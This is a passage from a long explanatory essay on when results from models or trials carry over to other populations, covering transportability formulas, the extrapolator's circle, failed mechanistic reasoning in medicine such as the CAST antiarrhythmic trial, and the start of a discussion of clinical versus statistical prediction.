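Pérez-González and Iranzo think evidence of mechanisms is most useful in a negative role, showing that an extrapolation is unjustified, rather than in a positive role, justifying one. One relevant difference between model and target is enough to show that an extrapolation is unjustified. The extrapolation would still hold only if unknown mechanisms cancelled that difference exactly, which is very unlikely in a complex system. To justify an extrapolation, researchers must exclude differences at all or most of the steps where they are likely, and even then an unknown mechanism can make it fail.

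Suppose a chain has ten steps at which people might differ from rats, each with a 95 percent chance of being similar, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are similar is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If researchers check five of them and find no difference, the chance rises only to 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. But if the first step they check differs in a way that matters, they don't need to check the rest.

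Pérez-González and Iranzo find many real examples of the negative role, including the European Medicines Agency's refusal to approve the drug abaloparatide. Besides aflatoxin, the successes they list for the positive role include the link between a cholesterol-rich diet and hardened arteries, extrapolated from rabbits to people, and the finding that benzo[a]pyrene causes cancer, extrapolated from animals to people. All of these successes come from biology. Steel looked for a positive example in the social sciences and acknowledged that he could not find one.

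Whether a difference between the model and the target blocks an extrapolation depends on the claim. Human cells formed more adducts than rats did. That difference would make it wrong to carry over the exact cancer rate from rats to people, but it supports the claim that aflatoxin causes cancer in people. Even when a difference does block an extrapolation, the effect may still occur in the target, though the model gives no reason to expect it.

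### Where the list of likely differences comes from

Comparative process tracing depends on knowing in advance where model and target are likely to differ. Steel says this knowledge rests on induction from known similarities between related mechanisms in a class of organisms. Toxicologists check phase II because they have found differences between species there with other chemicals. So the method does rely on a record, but it is a record of earlier comparisons at each kind of step, not of the new chemical. This avoids the original circle, because toxicologists can know that species often neutralise poisons differently without already knowing whether aflatoxin causes cancer in people.

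Failed extrapolations also belong in the record, and can add more to it than successful ones. In 1972 the Japanese biochemist Akira Endo and his colleagues isolated compactin, the first statin, which blocks an enzyme the body needs to make cholesterol. It had almost no effect on cholesterol levels in rats, and Endo's company nearly abandoned it. Endo kept studying how it worked and found that the rat liver responds by making more of the enzyme, which cancels the effect. This suggested that the drug would work in species without that response, and it did lower cholesterol in dogs and monkeys. Simple induction from the rats would have led to the wrong conclusion about people, who now take statins widely. After Endo's work, researchers testing such a drug on rats also knew to check whether the liver was making more of the enzyme.

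Biologists also have ways of judging similarity at steps they cannot observe. If many related species share a trait, their common ancestor probably had it, and another descendant of that ancestor probably has it too, because evolution modifies what is already there. They can also repeat an experiment on species that differ from one another as well as from people. The cholesterol research began this way, with experiments on rabbits in 1913. Researchers got the same result in various other species, though not in rats or dogs, long before anyone knew in detail how cholesterol harms arteries. A result in one species could come from some peculiarity of that species, but many unrelated peculiarities are unlikely to all produce the same result.

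None of this helps much where there are few earlier comparisons. TGN1412 could activate T cells without the other signals they normally need, so experience with ordinary drugs was probably a poor guide to which cells the researchers should compare. In the social sciences, the record is thinner still, and a policy can change the mechanism it relies on. Trott retells one of Steel's examples, in which an irrigation project let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone was better off. Then landowners found that renting harvesting machines suited the faster schedule better than hiring workers. Poor villagers lost wages, along with the feasts and bonuses that landowners had used to secure their labour. Even a perfect understanding of the village's economy before the project would have been an understanding of an arrangement that the project was about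 to end.

### Is evidence of mechanisms indispensable?

Some philosophers hold that reliably extrapolating a causal claim requires evidence of mechanisms. They start from Russo and Jon Williamson's 2007 thesis that establishing a causal claim normally requires showing both that the cause and effect are correlated and that a mechanism connects them. Both are needed because the correlation might be spurious and another mechanism might cancel out the first. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* applies this thesis to animal studies and concludes that an extrapolation is more reliable the more directly it establishes that model and target have similar mechanisms.

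Pérez-González and Iranzo reject the claim that knowledge of mechanisms is indispensable. They agree that people may respond differently to the same treatment, but argue that statistical methods can deal with this by comparing subgroups within a trial. Knowledge of mechanisms may suggest which subgroups to compare, as it did when researchers tested blood-pressure drugs in different ethnic groups, but so may rough medical experience, and researchers still use the trial data to test for differences. They also argue that evidence of mechanisms depends on context as much as statistical evidence does. Soldiers on fixed rations lose weight if they exercise more. People who choose their own meals burn calories by the same mechanism, but exercise also makes them hungry, and they may eat enough to gain weight.

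This second argument shows that similar mechanisms are not enough. Defenders of the thesis accept this, since they also ask for evidence of correlation. The first argument is more damaging, but it works best when the people we want to draw conclusions about resemble one of the subgroups in the trial. If the trial included nobody like them, we need some other reason to expect the same result.

Whether that reason must be evidence of mechanisms depends partly on what counts as such evidence. The pharmacology paper includes common ancestry and consistent results across varied species, because both make it more likely that the mechanisms are similar. On this broad view, extrapolation is hard to justify without evidence of mechanisms, but a person can have that evidence while knowing very little about how the mechanism works, as the early cholesterol researchers did. On a narrower view, which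 requires some knowledge of the parts and what they do, those researchers extrapolated reasonably without evidence of mechanisms.

Reiss would abandon the framework that both sides share. He objects to establishing a result in a model first and only then asking whether it carries over, because this suggests that every claim about people must begin as a claim about something else. He would start with a hypothesis about people and ask what evidence it needs, with animal experiments as one possible source. He also points out that researchers can usually study the target directly to some extent. They could not run a trial of aflatoxin on people, but they could measure exposure, test blood samples and look for mutations in human cells. The dilemma is sharpest when the only options are knowing nothing about the target and knowing everything that matters, and toxicologists are seldom in either position.

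## What exactly must be the same for a result to carry over?

The rat studies allowed toxicologists to conclude that aflatoxin causes cancer in people, but not how much. Doctors and governments usually need to know the size of an effect too. In *External Validity*, the computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) worked out what two populations must have in common before researchers can apply an effect size measured in one to the other. Their theory of *transportability* covers cases where researchers have run an experiment in the model population but can only observe the target, for example through surveys or medical records.

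Pearl and Bareinboim complain that earlier work mostly listed threats, meaning ways that carrying a result over can go wrong. They wanted to identify the assumptions under which it works. They suspect that researchers seldom state these assumptions because doing so attracts criticism.

### Reweighting by age

Their main example is a trial in Los Angeles whose result somebody wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trial had as many young participants as old ones and gave these recovery rates:

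| Participants | Untreated | Treated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Old | 30% | 34% | 4 points |
| Whole trial | 40% | 52% | 12 points |

Suppose also that only 10 percent of the target population is young. If young and old people there respond as they did in the trial, the expected gain is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 points, whereas simple induction would have predicted 12.

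The general rule is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group. P stands for a probability in the trial population and P\* for one in the target, and the vertical bar means "given". So P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of outcome y among trial participants in age group z when researchers give them treatment x, and P\*(z) is the share of the target population in that age group. Σ_z means that the two are multiplied for each age group and the results added. For treated people in the target this gives 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 34 = 37.6 percent recovering, and for untreated people 32 percent, the same difference of 5.6 points.

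The "do" distinguishes giving people a treatment from observing those who chose it. If old people seek the treatment more often and recover less often, the records of people who took it will make it look worse than it is. A randomised trial avoids this because chance decides who gets the treatment.

Pearl and Bareinboim trace the reweighting to a century-old tradition in demography. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2019), in *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie*, objects to Pearl's claim that such problems would have appeared hopeless before Pearl developed his methods. The theory of transportability adds an account of when this formula is the right one.

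### What a missing mark assumes

In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. In the example, arrows run from age to treatment, from age to recovery, and from treatment to recovery. To turn the graph into a *selection diagram*, researchers mark every variable whose value may be determined differently in the two populations. Here they would mark age, because something draws an older population to one city than to the other. They would leave recovery unmarked, thereby assuming that people of the same age who get the same treatment are equally likely to recover in both cities.

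Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, derive the formula from the diagram. In any population, the overall result is the average of the age groups' results, weighted by group size. Treatment does not change anyone's age, so the weights are the target's age shares, P\*(z). The age-specific results should also come from the target, but because recovery has no mark in the diagram, researchers can instead use the trial's age-specific results, which are the only trial data in the calculation.

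Data from the trial cannot justify the substitution. Suppose two target cities are each 10 percent young, and young people in both gain 20 points from the treatment. Old people gain 4 points in one city but lose 1 point in the other, perhaps because most of them there take a second drug that interferes with the treatment. The average effects are then 5.6 and 1.1 points. Researchers who have only the trial results and the age figures would make the same prediction for both cities, however large the trial was. To predict the difference, they need to know how the treatment works and what might interfere with it.

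Pearl and Bareinboim accept that knowing what two populations share is harder than knowing enough to draw a graph of one. Researchers who have no idea what the populations share must mark every variable as possibly different, and then no result carries over. If they mark only the treatment, a result can still carry over, because people's reasons for seeking a treatment do not change what it does when a doctor gives it to them.

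Even a difference that researchers can measure may call for different corrections, depending on its cause. In another of the paper's examples, nobody recorded age, but the researchers know how well each person speaks the language. Language skill is correlated with age but has no effect on recovery. Suppose all the old people in the trial scored high on language and gained 4 points, while all the young people scored low and gained 20. In the target population, 90 percent score high. If that is because 90 percent are old, the expected gain is 5.6 points. If the target has as many young people as old, and people there learn the language earlier, the expected gain is still 12. The language scores are the same in both cases, so researchers have to find out why they differ from the trial's.

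Bareinboim and Pearl have a procedure that, for any selection diagram, finds a formula for carrying the result over if one exists. If none exists, collecting more data of the same kind won't help. This can happen when something unmeasured affects both the variable that differs and the outcome. Suppose the cities differ in diet, and income affects both diet and recovery, but nobody recorded income. In a city with few food shops, even well-off people eat badly, so people with bad diets there may respond differently from people with bad diets in the trial.

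### Does the method require knowing the answer?

The philosopher Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that reweighting methods in economics fall into the extrapolator's circle, since they require so much knowledge of the target population that researchers could estimate the effect there directly. Populations can differ in how many people of each kind they contain, in how strongly a given factor alters the effect, and in which causes operate at all. Reweighting corrects only for the first of these differences. In Khosrowi's example, supplementary teaching might make schooling more effective in one place, because pupils review what they learned in class, and less effective in another, where classmates look down on those who need it. If more pupils in the second place receive it, reweighting would raise the estimated effect of schooling there when the estimate should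 be lower.

He writes the effect of the treatment as *b* + *gW*, where *W* is the factor that alters the effect, *g* is how strongly it does so, and *b* is the effect when *W* is zero. In the age example, *W* is the share of young people, *b* is 4 and *g* is 16, so the target's expected gain is 4 + 16 × 0.1 = 5.6. The 16 comes from the trial. The surest way to measure *g* in the target would be to give the treatment to young and old people there, but that experiment would also measure the effect itself, so researchers would no longer need the original trial.

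The age example partly answers him. The only information the calculation used from the target was the age mix, which anybody can look up in a census. Someone who knew that 10 percent of a city is young, and knew every arrow in its causal graph, still could not tell whether the treatment would add 5 points or 50. Pearl and Bareinboim call effects that researchers could estimate from the target's data alone *trivially transportable*, and this effect is not one of them.

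Khosrowi can reply that the calculation also relied on each age group responding the same way in both cities, which no census shows. He is right, but researchers can have evidence that two quantities are equal without measuring both. Suppose they know that the treatment works less well in old people because an ageing liver activates less of the drug. They could then use blood tests to compare liver function in the two cities, without treating anyone in the target city. The reasoning is circular only if repeating the trial there is the only way to support the assumption.

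The later paper *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (Khosrowi 2021) treats the problem as a matter of degree and renames it the *extrapolator's bind*. It requires a successful extrapolation to reach the kind of conclusion people wanted, with enough justification and accuracy, and with the original study still mattering to that conclusion. One sign that the study matters is that a different result would have changed the conclusion. In the age example, if the old had gained 8 points instead of 4, the prediction would have been 9.2 instead of 5.6, so the trial matters a great deal.

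By the same arithmetic, if the target's young people differ from those in the trial by 10 points, the prediction is off by 1 point, but the same difference among old people puts it off by 9. Researchers who can check only one group should therefore check the old people.

Khosrowi calls Bareinboim and Pearl's strategy the most ambitious and the most demanding. He doubts that analysts often know enough to say that one graph fits both populations, and thinks that those who do could often work out the effect without the study. His doubt is reasonable, particularly in social policy. His second claim is weaker, because a graph gives the size of an effect only when combined with data, and if a treatment is new to the target population, there are no data on people there who have received it.

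### Treatments that the target has never had

Khosrowi also distinguishes two kinds of extrapolation. In *attributive* extrapolation, researchers try to determine whether a suspected cause is responsible for an effect already observed in the target. In *predictive* extrapolation, they try to predict what a treatment or policy will do in a target that has not yet had it. The aflatoxin case was attributive. Many exposed people also had hepatitis B, another major cause of liver cancer, so researchers had to determine whether aflatoxin had contributed to the cancers doctors had already seen. The link between exposure and cancer remained after they took hepatitis B into account.

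Comparative process tracing compares model and target only at the steps likely to differ. Most questions in economics and public policy are predictive, and Khosrowi thinks this method cannot answer them with the statistical data that economists prefer. His example is a programme that reduced malaria in one population by giving out bed nets treated with insecticide. The nets work only if people hang them properly, and some may use them for fishing instead. In a target where nobody has ever handed out nets, the number of properly hung nets is zero and malaria is at its usual level. These figures would be the same whether people were going to sleep under the nets or fish with them. Handing out some nets in the target would show which they do, but it would also make the first study unnecessary.

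Some transport formulas have the same limitation. Suppose a drug prevents heart disease partly by lowering cholesterol, and it changes cholesterol by a different amount in the target population. Under Pearl and Bareinboim's assumptions, the correct weights are then P\*(z | x), the proportions of people at each cholesterol level among those in the target population who take the drug. If nobody there takes it, researchers have no data for estimating the weights.

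Khosrowi does not conclude that prediction is hopeless or that Steel's method is bad. Researchers could test the insecticide on mosquitoes caught in the target area, and they could ask people there what they would do with a free net or consult someone who knows the local customs. These answers can be wrong, since people misjudge their own behaviour and may tell officials whatever will get them a free net. Interviews alone also could not show how much malaria would fall, so the original study is still needed. His objection therefore applies more to relying on statistical data alone than to comparing mechanisms step by step.

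### Who decides what the child eats?

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright uses the term *support factors* for the other conditions a cause needs to have its effect. Striking a match lights it only if the match is dry and oxygen is present. A trial can show that a programme works where its support factors are present without identifying those factors.

Cartwright (2012) discussed a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. It covered rural areas with about 9 million people and combined extra food, health care and lessons for mothers on feeding their children. According to figures collected by Howick and colleagues, severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months, and a second phase also succeeded. World Bank evaluators credited this programme and other nutrition programmes in the same areas with half to three quarters of the decline there.

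In 1995 the World Bank began a similar project in Bangladesh. According to *Warranting the use of causal claims* (2012), the Bank based the project on the Tamil Nadu design and made little effort to adapt it. Independent reviewers later found little reason to believe the project had any impact.

Howick and colleagues think it unlikely that the relevant biology differed much between the two places. The explanations they report concern households. Families often used the extra food to replace other family members' meals, so mothers and young children did not eat more. The lessons were for mothers, but in rural Bangladesh men do the shopping, and in the sizeable minority of households where a wife lives with her mother-in-law, the mother-in-law is in charge of domestic matters. A mother could therefore learn what her child needed but have little say over what it ate.

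In a selection diagram, the chain would run from lessons to the mother's knowledge, to the child's food, and then to its growth. The mark showing where the two places differ belongs at the child's food. Researchers could have reweighted the result if the Tamil Nadu study had recorded who controlled the food and included enough households of each kind. If lessons produced a gain of 10 points where mothers controlled the food and none elsewhere, and mothers controlled it in 20 percent of Bangladeshi households, the expected gain in Bangladesh would be 2 points. But if mothers controlled the food in nearly all the Tamil Nadu households, the study would have contained almost no evidence about the other kind. Planners who knew the share of each kind in Bangladesh would then have known that they could not rely on the old result, but not what to expect instead.

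The planners could have asked who did the shopping before they spent anything on the programme. The answer would not have revealed the programme's effect, so this evidence avoids the circle. But they would have had to know that the question mattered. Evaluators identified the fathers and mothers-in-law after the project had failed, when they were looking for the cause. A planner who drew the graph beforehand with an arrow straight from the mother's knowledge to the child's growth would have had no variable for control over food, and so no reason to ask about it.

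## How has reasoning from mechanisms fared in medicine?

A planner who assumes that a mother's knowledge decides what her child eats has one step wrong in an otherwise sensible chain of reasoning. Doctors have chosen many treatments by similar reasoning, from a drug to its effect on the body to the patient's survival. Trials have tested some of these chains as a whole, from drug to survival.

### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

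Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats, which start too early in the heart's main pumping chambers. By the 1980s cardiologists knew that survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die than others whose hearts pumped equally well. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, so it seemed that these drugs would save lives.

Howick and colleagues describe the mechanism step by step. The patient swallows the drug, which passes from the stomach into the blood and reaches the heart. There it alters the heart's electrical activity and makes extra beats rarer, which should reduce sudden deaths. Pharmacologists understood the early steps well, and doctors could count the extra beats with a portable recorder.

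The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, for life-threatening rhythm disturbances and for milder ones that caused symptoms. The cardiologist Maloney (1989) reports in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that the manufacturers marketed them vigorously and that they also became extremely popular for suppressing benign extra beats. By April 1989, the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

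The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) had begun in June 1987. Its investigators recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but mild symptoms or none. They first gave these patients encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, to see whether it worked. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), the trial's first publication, 2,309 patients entered this stage, and a drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only those 1,727 went on to the main trial, where chance decided who received an active drug and who received a placebo. The investigators assigned 1,455 patients to encainide, flecainide or a placebo, with these results after an average of ten months:

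| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Died of a rhythm disturbance or survived a cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Died of any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The drugs had caused about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped using both in April 1989. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991). The trial continued with moricizine until 1991, when the investigators stopped that part too, because too many patients had died in their first two weeks on the drug and a long-term benefit had become unlikely (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992).

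### The link that failed

A drug had already suppressed extra beats in every patient in the main trial, so the mistake was in the last step, the assumption that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. The main evidence for that step was that patients with more extra beats died more often. But this correlation would also appear if a damaged heart caused both the beats and the deaths, and then suppressing the beats would leave the danger in place. Maloney adds that beta blockers, another class of drugs, did improve survival in such patients, apparently for reasons unrelated to the extra beats.

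The broken last link in the reasoning explains why the drugs did not help, but not why they killed patients. Howick and colleagues say the drugs activated an unsuspected mechanism. Doctors had some warning, because the FDA's labelling already listed the risk of worse rhythm disturbances in some patients. According to Maloney, advertisements in medical journals played down this risk.

Nobody knew how large the drugs' harmful effect would be in these patients. On placebo, about 12 patients in a thousand died of a rhythm disturbance or had a cardiac arrest, so even a perfect drug could have spared only those 12. A side effect that harmed 13 in a thousand would have outweighed that benefit. On the drugs, 45 in a thousand died of a rhythm disturbance or had a cardiac arrest, a net harm of 33. The trial's totals would be the same whether suppressing the beats did nothing and the drugs caused 33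 events, or suppressing them prevented 6 and the drugs caused 39.

The trial also did not show how the drugs killed patients. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, a recent review, attributes the deaths to scarring and poor blood supply in the patients' hearts. Doctors were right to stop prescribing the drugs to such patients before anyone had explained the deaths, but without an explanation they could not tell which other patients were in danger. Guidelines later warned against flecainide in many other kinds of heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, another recent review, argues that these warnings went well beyond the trial's evidence.

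### Hormones and sleeping babies

Hormone replacement therapy, which women take after the menopause, had an apparently good record as well as a plausible mechanism, and a trial overturned both, as one had overturned the mechanism in the antiarrhythmic case. Oestrogen seemed to lower fats in the blood, widen blood vessels and make clots less likely, all of which should protect the heart. Howick describes a 1987 study that compared the records of 2,656 women who took hormones with those of 3,437 who did not, over ten years or more. The women on hormones had lower death rates from every cause except cancer. Other studies had similar results, and doctors prescribed hormones widely. A large randomised trial published in 2002 then suggested that the treatment increased the risk of heart disease, stroke and breast cancer.

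In the earlier records, women who did not take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide, which hormones do not prevent. The two groups must have differed in other ways, some of which could also have affected their hearts. Researchers can adjust for smoking, but not for differences they have not thought of. The plausible mechanism made it easier to mistake a biased comparison for evidence of cause and effect.

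Some researchers have tried to reconcile the results with the *timing hypothesis* that hormones protect only women aged 50 to 59. Most women in the early studies had started treatment around menopause, whereas a larger share of those in the trial were over 60. Howick notes that many people question the hypothesis and that, even if it is true, the trial showed that the treatment is probably harmful for women over 60. If the hypothesis is right, the mistake was to extrapolate from younger women to older ones, and anyone who concluded from the trial that hormones harm all women made the reverse mistake.

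Howick also lists the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts. The paediatrician Benjamin Spock, whose childcare manual sold millions of copies, argued that a baby lying on its back might choke on vomit. He considered only one way in which a sleeping position might kill a baby, and babies who sleep on their fronts are more likely to die suddenly in their sleep. Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005) concluded in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* that researchers could have recognised the danger by 1970 if they had pooled the available studies. They estimated that earlier advice might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in the United Kingdom. Comparisons between babies corrected the reasoning without any randomised trial.

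### When is a chain good enough?

Howick still sees a role for mechanisms, but he argues that a description of a mechanism, even a true one, is not evidence that a treatment works. Knowing how the heart pumps blood does not tell a doctor what a pill will do. The evidence is an inference that traces what the treatment does to every relevant mechanism, through to an outcome patients care about, such as living longer. He calls this *mechanistic reasoning*.

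Few chains are complete in this sense. The body has to process every drug a patient swallows, yet Howick cites a standard chart of metabolism with 49 explanatory notes, some of them marking reactions whose mechanism or order is unknown. He also cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. He and his colleagues later included these gaps and reversals among their objections to using mechanisms to extrapolate.

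*Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2010) proposed rules for telling good mechanistic reasoning from bad, just as doctors distinguish good trials from bad ones. The chain from treatment to outcome must be "not incomplete", and the reasoner must allow for the possible complexity of the mechanisms. Howick's 2011 version states more explicitly that researchers must have identified the mechanisms linking the treatment to the outcome and established how they behave under treatment. Researchers must also allow for the fact that these mechanisms work only with some probability and may have opposing effects.

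The case for antiarrhythmic drugs broke both rules, and people could have seen this at the time. Nobody had established that suppressing extra beats prevents deaths, which is why CAST's investigators ran the trial, and nobody had weighed the possible benefit against the known risk of worse rhythms. The rules are less useful for hormone therapy, where the chain had no obvious gap. People can judge whether a chain is complete only by what they know at the time, so a chain may satisfy the rules until somebody discovers another path.

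Howick's example of good reasoning from mechanisms is the use of radiotherapy to treat large goitres, swellings of the thyroid gland that press on the windpipe. Clinical studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks them and is generally safe, and by simple mechanics a smaller obstruction lets more air through. Researchers still ran a trial in 2008, which found that patients breathed better, but Howick doubts that the trial was ethically justified. The reasoning was reliable largely because researchers had already measured most of its steps, and the treatment's side effects, in patients.

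Other successes have needed much less knowledge. *Mechanisms in clinical practice* (Tonelli and Williamson, 2020) discusses ivacaftor, a drug for cystic fibrosis. The disease is caused by a faulty gene for a protein that lets chloride pass in and out of cells. In some patients the protein reaches the cell surface but works poorly, and chemists designed ivacaftor to make one such variant work better. In trials, the drug improved the lungs and general health of patients with that variant, who make up fewer than 5 percent of all patients. Researchers still do not fully understand how the faulty protein leads to lung disease.

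Partial knowledge may have been enough for ivacaftor because the drug acts on the fault that starts the disease, so it should reduce whatever harm follows from that fault, including harm by routes nobody has traced. An antiarrhythmic drug suppressed a later feature of the disease, which could help only if that feature led to death. Doctors' understanding was incomplete in both cases, but the gaps led to more harm with the antiarrhythmic drug.

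### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

In much of his paper, Howick argues against Russo and Williamson's thesis that a causal claim normally needs evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism. The thesis also conflicts with evidence-based medicine, a movement that ranks evidence from randomised trials near the top and reasoning from mechanisms at the bottom.

*Establishing causal claims in medicine* (Williamson 2019) restates the argument for the thesis. Two things can be correlated in many ways without one causing the other. For example, something else may cause both, or researchers who measured many outcomes may have found one match by chance. If A causes B, some mechanism must lead from A to B, so evidence of a mechanism helps to exclude the other explanations. Williamson's example is mobile phones. Two large studies found a correlation between heavy use and certain cancers, but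 the evidence for a mechanism was weak, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer did not treat phones as an established cause.

Russo and Williamson also appealed to the case of Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician who showed that antiseptic procedures reduced deaths from childbed fever. His colleagues rejected the finding, arguably because nobody yet had a germ theory to explain it. Howick draws the opposite lesson, since many mothers and babies would have lived if doctors had acted on the figures alone. He adds that doctors have accepted other treatments without knowing how they work, including deep brain stimulation, which reduces tremors in advanced Parkinson's disease.

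Williamson replies that his thesis requires evidence that a mechanism exists, but not knowledge of its details, and that trials can supply this evidence. If enough independent, well-run trials find a large effect in the same direction, chance and bias become poor explanations. If there is also no other evidence against a mechanism, researchers may conclude that one exists, even if they cannot describe it. He concedes that trials rarely meet all these conditions. He also argues that the failed treatments support his thesis, because doctors relied on a mechanism without having established the correlation.

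That reply works less well for hormone therapy than for the antiarrhythmic drugs. Doctors thought they had both kinds of evidence, a mechanism and a correlation found in several studies. Williamson can say that they had not established the right correlation, because the thesis requires one that remains after researchers allow for every plausible alternative cause. He would be right, but doctors in the 1990s had no easy way to know that they had missed an alternative cause.

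Howick objects that inferring a mechanism from a trial is circular, since it assumes that every effect has a mechanism. But if Williamson is right that trials can provide evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism, he and Howick agree about most treatments that have been tested in many good trials. They disagree more when there are few trials, or when the trial results conflict with the rest of science.

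Williamson and Howick give different reasons for rejecting the result of a deliberately absurd trial from 2001. In 2000 the physician Leonard Leibovici randomly divided the records of 3,393 people who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996, and had someone pray for one group. That group had had shorter hospital stays and shorter fevers, with *p*-values of 0.01 and 0.04. Williamson says we should reject the result because nothing known to science could produce it. Howick thinks the trial's own weaknesses are reason enough to reject it. Deaths did not differ significantly, the median stays were only a day apart, and a researcher who measures several outcomes will often find one that differs by chance. Howick's criticisms are sound, but few readers would look for such weaknesses so carefully if the same figures came from a trial of an antibiotic.

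Refusing to rely on mechanisms can also lead to deaths. Some newborns' lungs are too immature to supply their blood with oxygen. Doctors developed a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, and early studies suggested that it raised survival from about 20 to about 80 percent. Researchers nevertheless ran at least five randomised trials, in which babies in the comparison groups died. Williamson, following the philosopher John Worrall, argues that the trials were unnecessary.

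A defender of trials can point out that hormone therapy also had a plausible mechanism and supportive early studies. But differences in habits could explain the lower death rate among women who took hormones, whereas it is hard to think of a hidden difference between babies that would quadruple survival. The machine's mechanism also has few steps, and doctors can check the main one by measuring the oxygen in the baby's blood.

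### A list of failures has no denominator

Even defenders of mechanisms accept that reasoning from them has a poor reputation. In *The EBM+ movement*, an introduction to work that would give mechanisms more weight, Wilde (2023) says such reasoning has a "pretty bad track record" and offers two explanations. A good story persuades people too easily, so they stop checking, and their knowledge of the mechanisms is usually incomplete.

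Most of the evidence for this record is a list of failures in a book by Howick. The list does not give a failure rate, because it leaves out the cases in which the reasoning was right. People remember the antiarrhythmic drugs because a trial overturned the case for them. Trials that confirm what doctors expected, like the one on goitres, attract less attention, and nobody runs a trial when the answer seems obvious.

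Drug development comes closer to a complete count of the successes and failures of reasoning from mechanisms. Tonelli and Williamson observe that reports of trials of new treatments almost always describe how the treatment is supposed to work. Yet only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, so a plausible mechanism is far from a guarantee of success. This figure does not show that mechanisms are worthless, because drugs also fail because of side effects or cost, and nobody tests large numbers of compounds chosen without a mechanism in mind for comparison.

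Drug programmes have succeeded more often when there was stronger evidence for the mechanism behind them. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, compared programmes with and without evidence from human genetics linking the drug's target to the disease it was meant to treat. Such evidence might be that people with an unusual version of the gene for the target get the disease more or less often than others. Programmes with this support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed, and the advantage was greater when researchers were more confident that they had identified the right gene.

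Genetic support matters because it tests the kind of link that failed in CAST. It indicates whether a difference in this part of the body changes the disease in people, which a correlation between extra beats and deaths could not show. Even so, if 8 percent of unsupported programmes succeeded, a ratio of 2.6 would mean about 21 percent of supported ones did, and about four in five would still fail. A gene acts from birth, whereas a drug is usually given after the disease has begun and may have other effects. The comparison is also not randomised, and companies may invest more in the programmes they believe in.

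Estimates of how often animal results hold in people depend heavily on what researchers count. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) reviewed 367 treatments tested in animals. Half reached a human study, but only 5 percent won regulatory approval. Where both animal and human results were available, positive results agreed 86 percent of the time. Approval is a strict measure, since a treatment can work in people and still be too toxic or too expensive. The 86 percent figure leaves out all the treatments that researchers abandoned before testing them in people, so it is a generous estimate of how often animal results hold.

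### A record that stopped at 65

Relying on trials without thinking about mechanisms has also led to disasters. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen killed elderly patients after succeeding in trials that included nobody over 65, even though many people who need arthritis drugs are older than that.

A frail old person's liver breaks the drug down more slowly, so the same daily dose builds up to a higher level in the body. Suppose a younger adult takes 30 hours to get rid of half the drug, and a frail old person takes 90. If both take one tablet a day, the younger adult will eventually carry an average of about 1.8 tablets' worth, and the older person about 5.4. The older patient would be exposed to three times as much of the drug, although the trials had tested its safety only at the lower level.

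Doctors could not have used this reasoning to predict how many patients would die, or even to know that the higher level was dangerous, because old people tolerate many drugs that their bodies clear slowly. But it gave them a reason to start with a lower dose and to measure the drug in the blood of a few elderly volunteers before prescribing it to thousands of patients.

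## Do experts who understand a case predict better than formulas fitted to past cases?

A doctor who gives a frail patient a smaller dose than the trials used is adjusting a general result because she understands something about this patient. Parole boards, admissions committees and psychiatrists similarly read a person's file and use their understanding of the person to predict what he or she will do. Psychologists have compared such predictions with those of simple formulas since the 1920s, and the formulas have usually done at least as well.

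### Two ways to use the same file

The psychologist Paul Meehl set out the comparison in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a clinic has a patient's age, history and test scores and wants to predict whether he will recover. In the *clinical* method, someone thinks about this information, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and makes a judgement. In the *statistical* method, a clerk puts the same information into a fixed rule, such as a weighted sum or a table of past recovery rates, which gives the same answer whoever applies it.

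Meehl's distinction concerns how people combine information, and a formula can use an expert's impressions as inputs. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe a study of patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was untreatable at the time. Pathologists rated each patient's biopsy slides on nine features and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but scores from a formula that combined the nine separate ratings were modestly related to survival. The pathologists had therefore picked up relevant information from the slides but lost it when they judged overall severity.

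Meehl thought a fair comparison should give the expert and the formula the same information and exclude any accuracy the formula gains by fitting chance patterns in the cases used to devise it. To exclude it, researchers usually fit the formula to one group of people and test it on another group from the same population.

### Predicting who will break parole

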